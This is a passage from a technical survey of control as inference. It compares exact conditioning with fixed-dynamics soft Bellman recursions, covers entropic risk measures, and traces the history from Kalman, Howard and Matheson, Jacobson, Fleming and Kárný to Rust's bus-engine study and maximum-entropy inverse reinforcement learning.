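In terms of $z$, exact conditioning takes the arithmetic mean of the next states' messages, while the fixed-dynamics recursion takes their geometric mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so exact conditioning never gives a higher soft cost than the fixed-dynamics recursion.

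### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one, at temperature 1 with a uniform reference. The safe action costs 3. The risky action costs 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9, so its expected cost is 9.

Exact conditioning gives the risky action a soft Q-value of $-\log(0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-10}) = 2.302$. This is below 3, and the resulting policy picks the risky action with probability

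$$\frac{e^{-2.302}}{e^{-2.302} + e^{-3}} = 0.668.$$

The fixed-dynamics recursion uses the expected cost of 9 instead, and its policy picks the risky action with probability $e^{-9}/(e^{-9} + e^{-3}) = 0.0025$.

The difference arises because the target distribution raises the risky action's probability of turning out well from 0.1 to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-10}) = 0.9996$. This shift carries a KL penalty of 2.298, close to $\log 10$, so exact conditioning weighs a guaranteed cost of 3 against a penalty of about 2.3 for assuming the good outcome. The penalty depends on how improbable the good outcome is and hardly at all on the cost of the bad one. If the bad outcome cost a million instead of 10, the policy would still pick the risky action with probability 0.668.

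Under the target distribution the expected cost is 1.00. A controller that uses the same action probabilities in the real system has an expected cost of 7.01, which is worse than the 6 it would get by choosing uniformly at random. The fixed-dynamics policy has an expected cost of 3.01.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Soft Q of risky action, exact conditioning | Probability of risky action, exact conditioning | Probability of risky action, fixed dynamics |
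| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | more than 0.999 | less than $10^{-26}$ |
| 1 | 2.302 | 0.668 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 8.414 | 0.368 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 8.954 | 0.4851 | 0.4850 |

The exact backup becomes more optimistic as the temperature $\lambda$ falls. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, it approaches the lowest cost among all possible next states, so the controller plans for the best case. With random dynamics, only the fixed-dynamics recursion approaches Bellman's recursion in this limit.

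The two recursions differ less as the temperature rises, because at high temperatures the exact backup is approximately the mean of $V_{t+1}$ minus its variance divided by $2\lambda$. They agree exactly when the variance is zero, which happens if the dynamics are deterministic or all possible next states have the same soft value.

### Imitating lucky trajectories

Exact conditioning can also be done in practice without equations, by collecting trajectories, keeping the successful ones and imitating their actions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) distinguishes how often states occur along successful trajectories from how often the imitator will visit them. These frequencies can differ because the successful trajectories benefited from lucky transitions, and the imitator copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". They are the same when the dynamics are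 deterministic, as in text generation, where each chosen word is added to the text (unless the model calls a tool whose output is random).

Russo nevertheless proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. This is consistent with the example, where conditioning raised the expected cost from 6 to 7.01, because "success" there means that the optimality variable comes out "yes", which happens with probability $e^{-\text{cost}}$. Conditioning raises the chance of a "yes" from 0.0749 to 0.0833. For a single decision, Russo shows that the relative improvement is the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their mean, which here is 0.1125. Conditioning therefore improves the average of $e^{-\text{cost}}$, but not necessarily the expected cost. This objection does not apply when success is a real yes/no event and the only goal.

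The fault appears in trained systems too. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action, given the state and the total reward still to come. A user asks it for a high total and carries out the actions it predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task with three actions, which the recorded policy chose equally often. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time, but its average reward, wins included, is $-2.5$. Among the trajectories that earned 1, a third used the gamble. A model that learns these proportions perfectly and is asked for a total of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns $-0.17$ on average, and more data does not change this.

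Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained by such conditioning always reaches its goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their method groups trajectories so that group membership carries no information about luck, and then conditions on each group's average reward. On the gambling task it scored the maximum of 1.0, compared with $-0.02$ for the Decision Transformer. On the number puzzle 2048, which adds random tiles, it scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

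### The entropic risk measure

Finance has a name for the average that exact conditioning takes over next states. For a random cost $X$ and a number $\theta$ other than zero, the entropic risk measure is

$$R_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\theta}{2} \mathrm{Var}(X),$$

where the approximation holds for small $\theta$. A positive $\theta$ penalises variability and gives risk-averse choices, the usual case in finance. A negative $\theta$ rewards variability and gives risk-seeking choices. Exact conditioning has $\theta = -1/\lambda$, and the fixed-dynamics recursion is the limit $\theta \to 0$, in which only the mean counts.

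The measure can also be written as an optimisation over alternative odds $q$. For negative $\theta$, the variational identity gives

$$R_\theta(X) = \min_q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \frac{1}{|\theta|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\Big\}.$$

For positive $\theta$, the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty is subtracted. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) gives this form in finance notation. A risk-seeking controller therefore plans as if the odds would shift in its favour, while a risk-averse controller plans as if an opponent would shift them against it.

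Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, use this measure to identify the objective that exact conditioning optimises when transitions are random. They keep the true dynamics but replace the KL divergence to the target with a Rényi divergence, a one-parameter family that includes KL. The resulting policy minimises the entropic risk of a trajectory's total cost plus $\lambda$ times its summed log-ratios $\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, with $\theta = \eta/\lambda$ and $\eta > -1$. The policy approaches the fixed-dynamics solution as $\eta$ goes to $0$ and exact conditioning as $\eta$ falls to $-1$.

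If the dynamics are deterministic, the same policy is optimal for every $\eta$. The cost still varies between trajectories, because a soft policy chooses its actions at random. But under the optimal policy, trajectories with lower cost are more likely relative to the reference. The cost plus $\lambda$ times the log-ratio is $-\lambda \log Z$ for every trajectory, so the total does not vary and the attitude to risk has no effect.

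A system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs shows how $\eta$ affects a continuous action. Suppose a cart is at distance $x$ from its target, a push $u$ costs $u^2/2$, the cart moves to $x + u$ plus noise of variance 1, and the terminal cost is half the squared remaining distance. At temperature 1 with a flat reference, Ito and Kashima's formula gives an average push of $-x/2$ for the fixed-dynamics solution. Exact conditioning gives $-x/3$, because under conditioning the noise is expected to move the cart part of the way to the target. A risk-averse controller with $\eta = 1/2$ has an average push of $-2x/3$.

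A 2009 theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer, cited in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), explains why both recursions belong to this family. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) gives a new proof that needs only two periods. Suppose a rule assigns a risk to every random loss so that a larger loss never has a lower risk, and adding a fixed amount to a loss adds the same amount to its risk. Suppose also that the risk is positive whenever a loss has a positive chance of occurring and no gain is possible. Finally, suppose that the rule depends only on the distribution of the total loss and can work backward in time, so that today's risk is the risk of tomorrow's risk. On a sufficiently rich probability space, the only such rules are the entropic risk measures, with the expected value at $\theta = 0$ and the worst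 case at $\theta = \infty$. The best case, $\theta = -\infty$, is excluded because it would give zero risk to any loss that might not happen.

The condition on the total loss is strong because the theorem requires a rule to treat two lotteries with the same odds alike, even if one is drawn tomorrow and the other next year. Beiglböck and colleagues show that letting the rule depend on when information arrives allows many more backward recursions, including ones built from the average of the worst outcomes at each step.

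### Separate weights for policy and transitions

In exact conditioning, a single temperature sets the penalty for changing the policy and for changing the transitions. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, give each its own weight. Write $\lambda_\pi$ for the weight on the policy, which is positive, and $\lambda_p$ for the weight on the transitions, which may have either sign. The problem is

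$$\min_\pi\, \operatorname*{opt}_q\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,q}\Big[C + \lambda_\pi \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0} + \lambda_p \sum_t \log \frac{q_t}{p}\Big],$$

where "opt" is a minimum if $\lambda_p$ is positive and a maximum if it is negative. The solution again runs backward in time:

$$Q_t(s,a) = c(s,a) - \lambda_p \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-V_{t+1}(s')/\lambda_p},$$

$$V_t(s) = -\lambda_\pi \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-Q_t(s,a)/\lambda_\pi}.$$

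The transitions freeze in the limit as $\lambda_p$ becomes very large, whether positive or negative. Bhole and colleagues set the reference policy equal to the policy being optimised, which removes the policy penalty and turns the soft minimum over actions into a hard one. Each setting gives a different answer for the safe and risky actions.

| Control problem | $\lambda_\pi$ | $\lambda_p$ | Q of risky action | Probability of risky action |
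| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | no penalty | frozen | 9 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | no penalty | 1 | 2.302 | 1 |
| Risk-averse | no penalty | −1 | 9.895 | 0 |
| Soft, fixed dynamics | 1 | frozen | 9 | 0.0025 |
| Soft, risk-averse | 1 | −1 | 9.895 | 0.0010 |
| Soft, mildly risk-seeking | 1 | 5 | 7.530 | 0.011 |
| Exact conditioning | 1 | 1 | 2.302 | 0.668 |

Earlier work, which Bhole and colleagues do not cite, also used separate weights. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, gave every node of a decision tree its own inverse temperature. In the limits of this parameter, a node takes the maximum, average or minimum over its branches, so one equation covers the agent's own choices, chance events and an opponent's moves. They suggest that the parameter reflects how much control the agent has over an event. On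 that reading, exact conditioning treats the controller as having as much control over chance events as over its own actions. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, used one weight for the policy and another for the agent's beliefs about unknown transition probabilities. Optimistic beliefs can encourage exploration, while pessimistic ones guard against errors in the model.

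Equal weights do have a computational advantage. In terms of the message $z = e^{-V/\lambda_\pi}$, the two equations combine into

$$z_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-c(s,a)/\lambda_\pi} \Big(\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, z_{t+1}(s')^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda_\pi}{\lambda_p}.$$

When the weights are equal, $r = 1$, so both powers disappear and the equation is linear in $z$. Holding the transition probabilities fixed corresponds to the limit $r \to 0$, which gives the geometric mean. Opposite weights give $r = -1$ and the harmonic mean. If only one next state is possible, the powers cancel for every $r$, so deterministic problems are linear for any attitude to risk.

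Because the equation is linear, one can estimate $z$ without a backward pass by running the reference policy on the real system many times and averaging $e^{-C/\lambda}$. For random dynamics, Bhole and colleagues find that this method requires equal weights, which make the controller risk-seeking unless it can actually change the outcome probabilities at the stated penalty, like the controller that biased Todorov's coin.

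Repeating the calculation, with each new policy as the next reference, widens the gap between the two solutions. Bhole and colleagues prove that with fixed dynamics, no round raises the expected cost. With equal weights, each round instead lowers the risk-seeking objective $-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-C/\lambda}]$ or leaves it unchanged. In the example, exact conditioning roughly doubles the odds of the risky action each round, so the action's probability rises from 0.668 to 0.801 and then 0.890. The policy converges to always taking this action, which has an expected cost of 9. The fixed-dynamics solution divides the same odds by about 400 each round.

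## First discoveries in control theory, 1960 to 1996

In 1960, Rudolf Kalman found an exact link between control and inference that involved no exponentials. He was studying filtering, which means estimating the present state of a moving system from noisy measurements. He found that the equation for the uncertainty of the best estimate has the same form as the equation for the cost of the best controller. Over the next 36 years, control theorists discovered most of the other parts of the formulation of optimal control as probabilistic inference, usually while working on other problems.

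### Kalman's duality

Consider a system whose state $x$ is a vector that changes continuously in time,

$$dx = (Ax + Bu)\,dt + C\,d\omega,$$

where $u$ is the control and $\omega$ is Brownian motion, which adds an independent Gaussian disturbance in every short interval. Cost accumulates at the rate $\tfrac12 x^\top Q x + \tfrac12 u^\top R u$ until a fixed end time. The lowest expected cost-to-go is $\tfrac12 x^\top P(t)\,x$ plus a term that does not depend on $x$, and the matrix $P$ satisfies

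$$-\dot P = Q + A^\top P + PA - P B R^{-1} B^\top P.$$

This is a Riccati equation, a differential equation that is quadratic in the unknown. It runs backward from the end time.

In the filtering problem there is no control and the state is hidden. The observer receives a signal $dy = Hx\,dt + D\,d\nu$, where $\nu$ is a second Brownian motion. The covariance $\Sigma$ of the estimation error satisfies another Riccati equation, which runs forward:

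$$\dot \Sigma = CC^\top + A\Sigma + \Sigma A^\top - \Sigma H^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} H \Sigma.$$

In *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (1961), Kalman and Bucy state the duality between linear filtering and linear-quadratic control as a theorem. Reversing time and transposing the matrices turns either problem into the other. Kalman first proved this by solving both problems and comparing the answers. A later proof assumed from the start that both solutions are linear, which made it "much simpler and less mysterious". Kalman and Bucy then used the duality to work out when the filter is stable and its error settles to a steady level.

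The one-dimensional system $dx = (x + u)\,dt + d\omega$ moves away from zero when left alone. If its cost rate is $\tfrac12(3x^2 + u^2)$, then far from the end time $P$ settles at the positive root of $3 + 2P - P^2 = 0$, which is 3, and the best control is $u = -3x$. In Kalman's dual problem, the hidden state drifts the same way, its noise has variance 3 per unit of time, and the observer measures it directly with unit noise. The error variance of the best estimate also settles at 3.

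*General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) gives two reasons why the duality proved hard to extend to nonlinear systems. First, the duality uses the transpose $A^\top$, which has no counterpart for a general nonlinear drift $b(x)$. Second, it matches $P$ with the wrong quantity. If probabilities are exponentials of negative costs, a cost of $\tfrac12 P x^2$ corresponds to a Gaussian weight $e^{-Px^2/2}$, whose variance is $1/P$, so a cost matrix should correspond to an inverse covariance.

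Todorov's remedy is to follow $S = \Sigma^{-1}$, as a variant of the Kalman filter called the information filter does. Since $\dot S = -S \dot\Sigma S$, the filtering equation becomes

$$\dot S = H^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} H - A^\top S - SA - S\,CC^\top S.$$

Its terms line up with those of the control equation in a new way.

| Control | Kalman's match | Todorov's match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $P$ | $\Sigma$ | $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
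| $A$ | $A^\top$ | $-A$ |
| $BR^{-1}B^\top$ | $H^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} H$ | $CC^\top$ |
| $Q$ | $CC^\top$ | $H^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} H$ |
| Time | reversed | reversed |

The minus sign on $A$ amounts to a second time reversal, which cancels the first, so both problems can have the same drift. The cost-to-go then matches the backward message, which is the likelihood of all future measurements given the present state. If $BR^{-1}B^\top = CC^\top$, $Q = H^\top(DD^\top)^{-1}H$ and every measurement is zero, this likelihood is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost-to-go}}$.

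In the example, the observer now measures $\sqrt3\,x$ with unit noise, the hidden state also has unit noise, and the likelihood of a long run of zeros is proportional to $e^{-3x^2/2}$. The state cost now corresponds to evidence that the state is near zero, and the control corresponds to the noise that could move the state there.

### Exponential costs

Exponential criteria entered control theory from the theory of decisions under risk. Bellman had touched on one in 1957, but Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave the first full treatment for Markov chains. They assumed that adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a lottery adds the same amount to its certain equivalent, the sure payment worth as much as the lottery. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property, and a linear utility gives plain expected value. In terms of costs, their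 controller with an exponential utility minimises the entropic risk $\tfrac1\theta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ of the total cost $C$.

For a finite number of steps, the solution is a backward recursion. With $W_{T+1}(s) = e^{\theta g(s)}$ and $\theta > 0$,

$$W_t(s) = \min_a\; e^{\theta c(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}(s').$$

For $\theta < 0$ the minimum becomes a maximum, because a lower cost then gives a larger exponential. In both cases $\tfrac1\theta \log W_t(s)$ is the certain equivalent of the future cost.

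For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson developed a form of policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. Under a fixed policy, every step multiplies $W$ by the same matrix, so in the long run each step scales $W$ by $\rho$, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The certain equivalent cost per step is $\tfrac1\theta \log \rho$.

Suppose two machines each alternate between a good state that costs nothing per step and a bad state that costs 2. The first switches state with probability 0.5 at every step and the second with probability 0.1. Both cost 1 per step on average. At $\theta = 1$, the certain equivalents are 1.43 for the first machine and 1.90 for the second, which is worse because its bad spells last longer. At $\theta = -1$, they are 0.57 and 0.10, and the second machine is better because its good spells also last longer.

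Discounting needs more care with exponential costs than in ordinary control. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* point to work by Peter Whittle on why the discounted solution depends on how the discount is interpreted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 per step adds up to exactly 10, with no risk. If 0.9 is instead the probability that the task continues after each step, the total is 10 only on average. Its certain equivalent is 30.3 at $\theta = 0.1$ and infinite once $\theta$ reaches 0.106. Building the discount into the dynamics therefore changes the problem for exponential costs, though not for expected costs.

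A year later Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the linear-quadratic problem with an exponential criterion of either sign. The best control is still linear in the state, $u = -R^{-1}B^\top P x$, but in continuous time the Riccati equation gains a term:

$$-\dot P = Q + A^\top P + PA - P\big(BR^{-1}B^\top - \theta\, CC^\top\big)P.$$

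At $\theta = 0$ the noise matrix $C$ drops out, so the best controller for the noisy system is also the best for the same system without noise. This property, called certainty equivalence, fails for every other $\theta$. In the runaway example, the long-run control is $-3x$ at $\theta = 0$, $-1.82x$ at $\theta = -1$, where the design assumes helpful noise, and $-5.16x$ at $\theta = \tfrac12$. At $\theta = 1$ the quadratic term vanishes and $P$ grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, so no long-run controller exists.

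Jacobson also showed that each controller solves a game without noise. A second player adds a push $Cw$ to the dynamics, which adds $-\tfrac{1}{2\theta}|w|^2$ to the cost rate. For positive $\theta$, the second player tries to raise the total cost, but the added term lowers it more for larger pushes. For negative $\theta$, the two players cooperate to lower the total cost.

In both papers the exponential applies only to chance events. The controller takes a hard minimum over its actions, so its policy is deterministic and is not kept close to a reference policy.

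### The logarithmic transform

In continuous time, the Bellman recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Let the drift be any function $b(x)$, so that $dx = (b(x) + Bu)\,dt + C\,d\omega$, and let the cost rate be $q(x) + \tfrac12 u^\top R u$. The equation for the cost-to-go $V(x,t)$ is

$$-V_t = \min_u \Big\{ q + \tfrac12 u^\top R u + (b + Bu)^\top V_x + \tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(CC^\top V_{xx}) \Big\},$$

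where subscripts denote derivatives. The minimum is at $u = -R^{-1}B^\top V_x$, and substituting it gives

$$-V_t = q + b^\top V_x + \tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(CC^\top V_{xx}) - \tfrac12 V_x^\top B R^{-1} B^\top V_x.$$

The last term makes the equation nonlinear. Now write $V = -\lambda \log z$. The derivatives become

$$V_t = -\lambda \frac{z_t}{z}, \qquad V_x = -\lambda \frac{z_x}{z}, \qquad V_{xx} = -\lambda \frac{z_{xx}}{z} + \lambda \frac{z_x z_x^\top}{z^2}.$$

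Substituting these and multiplying by $-z/\lambda$ gives

$$-z_t = -\frac{q}{\lambda} z + b^\top z_x + \tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(CC^\top z_{xx}) + \frac{1}{2z}\, z_x^\top \big(\lambda B R^{-1} B^\top - CC^\top\big) z_x.$$

If $\lambda BR^{-1}B^\top = CC^\top$, the last term is zero and the equation is linear. The condition requires noise to act only in directions the controller can push, and to be strongest where the control cost is lowest. Todorov shows that the quadratic control cost then equals a KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled systems. Conditioning on low cost therefore changes the dynamics only in ways the controller can reproduce, so the best achievable policy matches exact conditioning.

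*Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control* (Fleming, 1978) used the transform in the opposite direction, from a linear equation to a control problem. The linear equation described a particle that drifts with velocity $b(x)$ under weak noise of strength $\varepsilon$. Fleming wanted the small probability $g$ that the particle leaves a region through a chosen part of the boundary. The function $J = -\varepsilon \log g$ is the lowest expected cost of a control problem in which the controller chooses a velocity to replace the drift. The cost depends on the squared difference between the two velocities, with a large penalty for leaving anywhere else. The noise strength acts as the temperature, and as it goes to zero, the problem becomes finding the single lowest-cost path out.

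Suppose a particle starts midway between 0 and 1 and drifts left at speed 1, with noise of strength 0.1. The probability that it leaves on the right is $1/(e^{10}+1)$, about 1 in 22,000, so $J$ is almost exactly 1. The optimal controller moves the particle right at speed 1. This differs from the natural drift by 2, so the control cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^2 = 2$ per unit of time. The trip takes about half a unit of time, which gives a total cost of about 1. Asymptotic formulas for such probabilities already existed, but Fleming's method gave a new proof and explained them in terms of the control cost of forcing the rare event.

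Fleming credits Eberhard Hopf with an earlier use of a similar transform, on Burgers' equation from fluid mechanics. Charles Holland had independently applied it to the dominant eigenvalue of Schrödinger's equation.

In 1982 Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter applied the logarithmic transform to nonlinear filtering. The unnormalised density of the hidden state, given the measurements so far, satisfies a linear equation. Taking the logarithm of the density turned this into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of a control problem, and they used control arguments to bound the density at distant states. Todorov considers their version less natural than his own because it uses the density given past measurements, while a cost-to-go concerns the future.

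In Todorov's version, the observer measures $dy = h(x)\,dt + d\nu$. If every measurement is zero, the backward message satisfies the linear equation for $z$ at temperature 1, with $q = \tfrac12 |h(x)|^2$. For a smooth measurement record, the state cost is $\tfrac12|h(x)|^2 - h(x)^\top \dot y$. This is half the squared difference between the expected signal $h(x)$ and the recorded signal $\dot y$, apart from a term that does not depend on the state. Every nonlinear filtering problem of this kind has a control counterpart. Control problems that meet the noise condition have a filtering counterpart, and Todorov conjectures that the others may have none.

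To find only the most probable path of the hidden state, Todorov takes negative logarithms of the probabilities, which turns the Viterbi algorithm into a Bellman recursion. The measurement probabilities then give the state cost and the transition probabilities give the control cost, for any sequence of measurements.

### Fully probabilistic design

In *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design* (1996), the Prague control theorist Miroslav Kárný explains that minimising an expected loss takes so much computing that it has limited practical use. To reduce the computation, he has the designer specify an ideal distribution over all the actions and states in the closed loop instead of a loss. The designer then looks for the policy whose actual trajectory distribution has the smallest KL divergence from this ideal.

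Šindelář, Vajda and Kárný (2008), in *Stochastic Control Optimal in the Kullback Sense*, give the recursion in its clearest form. They credit the 1996 paper with the solution for Markov systems and extend it to systems that depend on their whole history. For a Markov system, let $\pi^I(a \mid s)$ and $p^I(s' \mid s,a)$ be the ideal policy and ideal transitions. Starting from $\gamma_{T+1} = 1$,

$$\alpha_t(s,a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, p^I(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \log \gamma_{t+1}(s'),$$

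$$\gamma_t(s) = \sum_a \pi^I(a \mid s)\, e^{-\alpha_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi^I(a \mid s)\, e^{-\alpha_t(s,a)}}{\gamma_t(s)}.$$

The smallest achievable divergence is $-\log \gamma_1(s_1)$.

With $V = -\log \gamma$ and $Q = \alpha$, this is the fixed-dynamics recursion at temperature 1, which Kárný had 14 years before Ziebart. The reference policy is $\pi^I$, and the cost of an action is the divergence between its actual and ideal consequences.

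A designer who already has a cost can convert it by using the target distribution $p^*$ as the ideal. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, the divergence between the true odds and the optimistic odds in $p^*$ is 6.70 for the risky action and zero for the safe one. Kárný's recursion therefore gives the same policy as the fixed-dynamics solution.

An ideal distribution can also express aims that an ordinary cost on states cannot. Suppose the ideal next state is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an action leads to a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The divergence from the ideal is $\tfrac12(m^2 + v - 1 - \log v)$. The $m^2$ term is a quadratic cost, but the terms in $v$ are smallest at $v = 1$. An action that gives mean 0 and variance 0.1 therefore has a divergence of 0.70 because it is more precise than the ideal, whereas under a quadratic cost less variance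 is always better. If the actions cannot affect the variance, the terms in $v$ do not change the policy.

Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, extended the method to states that cannot be observed directly. A filter computes the probabilities of the hidden state from the data so far, and the recursion averages $\alpha$ over them. When every distribution is Gaussian, the result is the complete linear-quadratic design with a Kalman filter. The weight matrices of the quadratic cost become inverse covariances of the ideal distribution, which helps the designer choose them. Kárný and Guy also note that the policy never takes an action that the ideal policy rules out, so hard limits on the controls need no separate treatment. The method still requires integrals over many variables, and they name computational complexity as the main obstacle.

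### Separate literatures

These authors rarely cited one another. Kárný and Guy's 15 references include textbooks on stochastic control and graphical models, but nothing by Kalman, Howard and Matheson, Jacobson or Fleming. Šindelář, Vajda and Kárný cite none of them either. Todorov's 2008 paper cites Kalman, Holland, and Fleming and Mitter, and describes the exponential transformation as well known. It also cites early machine-learning work on planning by inference, but not Howard and Matheson, Jacobson or Kárný, even though Kárný's recursion is the closest of these results to the discrete problems that Todorov had introduced two years earlier.

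Machine-learning researchers probably overlooked this work partly because control theorists were asking different questions and using different terms. Someone looking for random policies that trade reward against entropy had little reason to read about certain equivalents or exit probabilities, and the controllers in the first two of these papers were deterministic. Fleming's transform was mainly a tool for proofs. Kárný's papers contained random policies and a KL objective, but they appeared in control journals, used the notation of closed loops and ideal densities, and assumed a known model, whereas reinforcement learning starts without one. By 2025 control researchers were making the connection themselves, and Bhole and colleagues call Kárný's work an early predecessor of control as inference.

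## Inferring costs from observed choices, 1987 to 2010

Control theorists start from a cost and compute a policy. Economists often face the inverse problem, in which they observe what people do and want to know which costs would explain it. The economist John Rust worked on such a problem in the 1980s. His solution, published nine years before Kárný's paper, contains the fixed-dynamics recursion, which he derived without using a distribution over trajectories or a KL divergence.

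### A hidden bonus for each option

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine, whose running costs rise with mileage, or pay for a rebuilt one, which resets the mileage to zero. If mileage is the whole state, the optimal policy is to replace an engine once its mileage reaches a fixed threshold. But Zurcher had replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, so a single threshold can't explain his choices.

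The usual remedy was to compute the optimal decision and add a random error. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the agent plans as an optimiser and then randomly departs from the plan. He instead assumed that Zurcher knew things the records leave out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a shortage of service bays. Each option $a$ has a bonus $\varepsilon_a$ that Zurcher sees and the researcher doesn't. Zurcher picks the option with the lowest $Q_a - \varepsilon_a$, where $Q_a$ is the option's cost including its future consequences. His policy is deterministic but looks random to the researcher.

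Rust gave the bonuses a Gumbel distribution, extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of choices without future consequences. A Gumbel variable with scale $\lambda$ satisfies $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x/\lambda})$ and has mean $0.577\lambda$. Suppose the bonuses are independent, and let $M = \max_a(\varepsilon_a - Q_a)$ be the net benefit of the best option. $M$ is below $x$ only if every option's net benefit is, so

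$$P(M \le x) = \prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x+Q_a)/\lambda}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-m)/\lambda}\big), \qquad m = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{-Q_a/\lambda}.$$

$M$ is therefore a Gumbel variable too, shifted by $m$. Rust shifts the bonuses to have mean zero, so $M$ has mean $m$. The expected net cost of the best option is then $-m$, the soft minimum of the costs $Q_a$.

The softmax follows from the same calculation. With the original bonuses, the probability density that option $a$ wins with net benefit $y$ is its own density at $y$ times the probability that all the others are lower:

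$$\frac1\lambda e^{-(y+Q_a)/\lambda} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(y-m)/\lambda}\big).$$

Dividing by the density of $M$ at $y$ leaves

$$\pi(a) = e^{-(Q_a+m)/\lambda} = \frac{e^{-Q_a/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{-Q_b/\lambda}}.$$

Since $y$ has dropped out, this is the probability that the agent chooses $a$, and the winning net benefit has the same distribution whichever option wins. Its mean is $m$, so the chosen option's bonus averages $m + Q_a = -\lambda \log \pi(a)$, which is larger for options the agent is less likely to choose. Averaged over the agent's choices, the bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the choice probabilities.

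When the cart is in the middle position with one step to go, moving costs 2 in total and staying costs 5. At $\lambda = 1$, an agent with hidden bonuses moves with probability 0.953. The visible cost averages 2.142 and the bonus on the chosen action averages 0.191, so the net cost averages 1.951, the soft minimum of 2 and 5.

For a sequence of decisions, Rust assumes that the bonuses are drawn anew each month, depend on the past only through the current state, and don't affect the next state. The expected net cost-to-go before the agent sees the bonuses, $V(s)$, is then the soft minimum of $Q(s,a)$ over actions, where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate cost plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the average of $V$ over next states. This is the fixed-dynamics recursion with every action weighted equally. The average over next states is an ordinary one because Zurcher chooses after seeing the bonuses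 but before learning how far a bus will run.

### What the bus records showed

Rust had monthly records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, and estimated the model on 104 of them, or 8,156 bus-months. In his nested fixed point algorithm, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman recursion for a trial set of costs, and an outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's decisions as probable as possible. With mileage divided into 90 intervals, one trial on the full records took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

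The estimates are in units of $\lambda$. A replacement engine for the newer buses costs 11.7 units, and Zurcher put the actual price at \$9,499, so $\lambda$ is about \$810. Rust calculated that monthly running costs on these buses rise by \$3.75 for every 5,000 miles, compared with \$1.70 on the 1975 buses. This explains why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more.

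Several shapes for the running-cost curve passed Rust's statistical tests, but they implied different replacement probabilities for buses with very high mileage, of which there were few. So Rust showed the probabilities to Zurcher, who chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8 percent a month after 350,000 miles. These come from costs that rise linearly or with the square root of mileage.

### Matching feature totals

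Machine-learning researchers took up the inverse problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They wanted programs to learn tasks from demonstrations when nobody could write down the cost. Researchers commonly assume that the cost of a trajectory is a weighted sum $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ of features, such as the miles driven on each type of road. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng pointed out in 2004 that a learner whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's has the same expected cost, whatever the true weights are. But many trajectory distributions have the same averages.

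In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because it expresses no preference among trajectories beyond what the feature totals require. Let $\tilde f$ be the demonstrated averages. For deterministic dynamics, the Lagrangian is

$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau) \log p(\tau) - \theta^\top \Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) - \mu \Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big),$$

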